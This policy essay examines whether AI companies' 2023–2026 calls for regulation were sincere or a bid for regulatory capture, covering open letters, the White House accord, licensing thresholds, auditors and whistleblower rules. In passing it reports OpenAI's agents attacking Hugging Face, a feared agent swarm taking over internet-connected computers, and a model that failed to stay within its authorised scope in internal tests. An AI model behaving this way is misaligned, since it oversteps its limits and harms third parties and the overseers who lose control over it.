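In May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, then the market leader, proposed to a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face objected that requiring a licence to train a model was like requiring one to write code, and that it would concentrate power in a few hands. Altman replied that regulatory capture was bad and that the rules should exempt small companies and open-source developers below the threshold. The next month *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied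 European officials against treating general-purpose systems like its own as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The two positions are compatible, since Altman mainly wanted licences for more powerful systems that did not yet exist. But under both, the products OpenAI was already selling would probably have avoided the strictest rules.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, has pressed the charge of regulatory capture hardest. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account from Freedom Bunker, reports that he accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Earlier that year he had granted that losing control of AI was a legitimate worry, but he thought the companies exaggerated it far beyond the evidence. In August 2026 he attacked the idea of a self-regulatory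 body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, calling it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where American drivers queue for licences. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, had proposed the body that summer, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft had praised the idea, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart's *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026).

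Regulation has protected established companies before. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column by Erick Erickson, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for forty years without ever approving a new major carrier. Safety rules for AI could have a similar effect, but the charge against the AI companies depends on what they asked for and what they did.

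### What they asked for in 2026

On 28 July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, and the total later passed 1,300. The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They wrote that competition kept every company and country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* stressed that they were asking for preparations, not for a slower pace now.

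Six weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) did ask for a slower pace. His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which made him fear that within a year a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet. Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the general direction. But Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own decision to hold back a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

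Zuckerberg did sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, as did the leaders of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

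By 30 November Congress had passed nothing, and Amodei published a second essay outlining a law. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, records that Altman and Greg Brockman called the same day for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence.

| | What its backers asked for or agreed to | Would it slow anyone down? | Who could enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
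| Staff letter, July | Government help in building tools for a coordinated slowdown | Not yet | Nobody |
| Amodei's first essay, September | Outside evaluators inside companies, then limits agreed among companies and later among countries | Yes, if others agreed | Governments, in part |
| White House accord, September | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | No | Nobody |
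| Amodei's second essay, November | Compulsory risk assessments, tests and evaluators, and a wait before a new model helps to build the next | Yes, if Congress acted | Regulators, who could block a model |

Other critics thought even the last of these was too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who, with Senator Bernie Sanders, has proposed banning AI too powerful for people to control. The ban would remove the products the leading companies are racing to sell, so it is hard to suspect its backers of protecting those companies.

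### Whom the rules would bind

Sacks replied to the second essay that testing and audits are fixed costs, which only a large company can spread over billions in sales. He also objected to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of the computing used to train a model. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said this was about a hundredth of what the leading models use, so it would apply to many smaller developers.

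His first point is sound economics, but in the second he overlooks half of Anthropic's proposed test. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) recommended covering only developers that pass the computing threshold and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up with $50 million in revenue could train a very large model and remain exempt. The state laws in California and New York, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, also depend on revenue of $500 million or more.

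According to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that such thresholds protect them. They have some reason to, since many build on the large companies' models and may end up paying part of the cost. The thresholds can also change. Anthropic itself wants an agency to review the criteria every year and suggests that a test based on capabilities might one day be needed. Such a test could cover a small company with an efficient model.

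A waiting period would protect incumbents in another way, by making it harder for the largest companies to overtake one another. Suppose, with invented figures, that two leading companies each take six months to build a model, and one is three months behind the other. If both must wait three months before a new model may help to build the next, each cycle takes nine months and the gap between them stays the same. If the second company works faster, it will still catch up, but more slowly than it would without the wait. A small company six months behind and exempt from the wait would catch up after two models, when the rule would probably begin to apply to it. So the rule would help smaller companies gain ground, contrary to what Sacks fears.

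Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He said this openly to persuade competitors who feared losing their place, so it is not evidence of a hidden motive, but it does show that he foresaw the benefit to whichever company was ahead. Karpf wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that this was now Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public. The Patriot Post, which also carried Erickson's column, accused the companies in *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) of wanting antitrust law suspended so that they could form a cartel. Amodei had written that some forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. Competitors who agree to produce less are doing what a cartel does, whatever their reason, so it matters that someone other than the companies sets the limits.

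Amodei asked a Senate committee for AI regulation in July 2023, when Anthropic was a small challenger to OpenAI. This counts in his favour, because a company that wanted rules only to protect a lead would have had little reason to ask before it had one. But a challenger can also hope that rules will slow the leader.

### What the companies gave up

OpenAI paused parts of its work on new models after the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Pachocki's view that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. In September, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Anthropic postponed the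 first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

The AI companies gave something up by delaying, whereas the cigarette companies that promised research in 1954 went on selling throughout. But OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence of public spirit than they appear, because a company whose agents have broken into somebody else's computers has selfish reasons to stop and repair the agents. Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence, because no incident forced it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile report, relays Amodei's description of six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It adds that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

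In February 2026 Anthropic also rewrote its safety policy and dropped a more demanding promise, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters in *AI*, notes that Anthropic makes itself wait 14 days before a new model may help to improve the next, while Amodei wants Congress to make every company wait 60 to 90 days. Parekh also reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent that morning. A single morning's trading proves little, but investors evidently did not think the delay would ruin the company.

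Sacks's answer to these calls, as a headline in Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) put it, was that a company does not need Washington's permission to slow down. That is true, but the companies' failure to slow down much on their own is consistent with their calls for rules being either sincere or cynical. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes each company as doing best by racing, whatever the others do, although all might prefer to slow down together. A sincere company in that position would race and ask for a binding rule, and so would a cynical one that expected the rule to favour it.

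There is evidence of the danger beyond the companies' own statements. Hugging Face was a victim, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack independently. Amodei admits to similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic. All of these were failures by the largest companies, so they support rules for those companies much more strongly than rules for start-ups.

### Who chooses the auditor

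In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, gave the White House voluntary commitments on AI safety. O'Brien and Miller noted that some of these called for outside oversight but did not say who would audit the companies or hold them to account. The 2026 accord has the same gap. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing, and that the companies will set the standards in meetings among themselves. Each company may therefore choose its own examiner, as Ethyl once chose Robert Kehoe.

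Three months before signing the accord, Anthropic warned in its framework of "evaluator shopping", in which a company looks for the evaluator that will ask the least of it. It suggested that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. It also wanted evaluators to have no financial stake in the developer, receive the unredacted risk report, and be free to publish their disagreements. The accord includes none of these measures. Anthropic may have thought a weak agreement was better than none, but the one it signed falls well short of its own advice.

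The most substantial voluntary step is the embedded evaluator, an outsider with access like an employee's. Amodei took the idea from banking, where supervisors work inside the banks they oversee, but those supervisors have legal powers that an invited evaluator lacks. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitment excellent but writes that neither is giving evaluators the full access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect. He also asks who will decide whether a company's risk report is good enough.

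Government can add to the imbalance. In August 2026 the White House discussed a framework for evaluating AI models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but declined to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" (Fortune, 2026). Officials may have had security reasons, as the health department did for withholding its reviewers' names. But start-ups could not prepare for rules they had never read, while their largest competitors had seen them. This is the clearest advantage any incumbent gained in this affair, though nobody has shown that the companies asked for the secrecy.

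Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, complained that Amodei had written pages on controlling AI and nothing on controlling the officials who could switch it off. The June framework partly addresses this. Under one of its options, the agency would have to go to court to block a model, could act only on listed violations, and would have to treat equally capable models alike. However, Anthropic also wants public records laws to exempt the safety incidents that companies report to the government. Companies could then keep their worst failures from critics unless the agency or an evaluator chose to publish them.

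### What would separate the two readings

Judge Kessler could rule on the tobacco companies' purpose because she had their memos. No comparable documents from AI companies are public. The closest is a draft federal bill that leaked in October 2026 after Anthropic gave it to a few congressional offices.

In his second essay Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he opposed weakening companies' liability for harm. An incumbent seeking protection would usually want a single national rule instead, with immunity for those who follow it. But Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have overridden some state laws. Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, defended this in a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He argued that federal law displaces state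 law in other dangerous fields, citing the Atomic Energy Act. He said that some members of Congress would not pass a bill unless it limited regulation somewhere, and promised to revise the text so that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators. Mowshowitz answered that the draft's federal standard was too weak to justify overriding state laws.

Anthropic may have made a concession it disliked to win votes, or it may have privately asked for something weaker than it supported in public. Earlier drafts and notes of meetings with congressional staff could settle this by showing who first asked for the override. Lobbying records would also help in judging OpenAI, whose public and private positions differed in 2023.

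Companies' future conduct will also help show whether they mainly fear the danger or the competition. A company that fears the danger would probably accept an evaluator it did not choose, and go on asking for rules after a competitor overtakes it. Trying to extend the rules to smaller or open-weight developers, whether or not tests show that their models are dangerous, would suggest that a company mainly fears competition. Anthropic has called for a crackdown on rivals that copy its models on a large scale by training on the models' answers, but Willison quotes its statement that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

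Congress can act before any of this is settled. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but would not let Anthropic and OpenAI design it. That seems sensible, since their request for rules may be both sincere and self-serving.

### Insiders' freedom to warn

While AI companies were asking the world to take the dangers of AI seriously, OpenAI was making it financially risky for former staff to discuss them. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that the company had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it or reveal that the promise existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Altman apologised and said that he had not known of the threat to people's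 shares and that OpenAI had never carried it out. *Vox* then published company documents that contained the provision and had his signature on them. OpenAI released former staff from the agreements.

That June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism over risk, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. They accepted that companies could protect trade secrets. They noted that whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of illegal acts, while much of what worried them was legal, as it had been for tobacco company chemists in the 1950s.

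The law has since met some of the 2024 signers' demands. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers in California may not retaliate against staff responsible for managing safety risks who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and the largest developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. Anthropic's framework would extend protection to all employees and contractors and forbid contracts that restrict such reports. But the protected recipients are the agency, federal authorities and "other appropriate recipients", which may not include a newspaper, and the signers also wanted protection for cases in which the authorities do nothing.

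Staff who disagree with their employers are a better test of this freedom than the July 2026 letter, which Amodei and other senior executives also signed. Axios reported in November that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed some of the report. Neither company had a duty to publish these opinions, so the public learned of them through a reporter.

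### Asilomar as a model for AI

In 2009 Eric Horvitz, then president of the main American association for AI research, held a meeting at Asilomar on the long-term future of the field, choosing the place to recall the biologists' meeting of 1975. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, brought researchers and company leaders to the same conference centre. They agreed on 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of participants. One was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The institute quoted the principles in its open letter of March 2023, which asked all laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

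*What open letters have been written about AI safety?* compares the signatories of these documents. Leaders of AI companies endorsed the 2017 principles, as did Yann LeCun, who doubts that AI threatens human survival. In 2023 Musk was the only company leader to sign the call for a pause, but later that year the heads of all the major companies signed a one-sentence statement that AI could cause extinction. As of October 2025 none of them had signed another statement, which demanded limits on superintelligence. Until 2026, company leaders acknowledged the danger but were mostly unwilling to sign anything that would restrict their own work.

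The biologists, by contrast, held back their own experiments before they wrote any rules. The NIH, which funded them, could also make those rules a condition of nearly everybody's grants, while the largest AI companies pay for their own research.

The complaint of Jasanoff and her colleagues about the narrow agenda in 1975 extends easily to a meeting of AI developers who discuss how to build powerful systems safely but not whether people want them. Paul Berg himself saw another limit. In a 2008 article in *Nature*, he urged scientists at publicly funded institutions to work out rules with the public as early as possible, warning that once company scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late". Company scientists already dominated the building of large AI models when the 2023 letter appeared. Berg may have been too pessimistic, since California and New York have both passed laws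 that bind those companies, but legislators rather than scientists made those rules.
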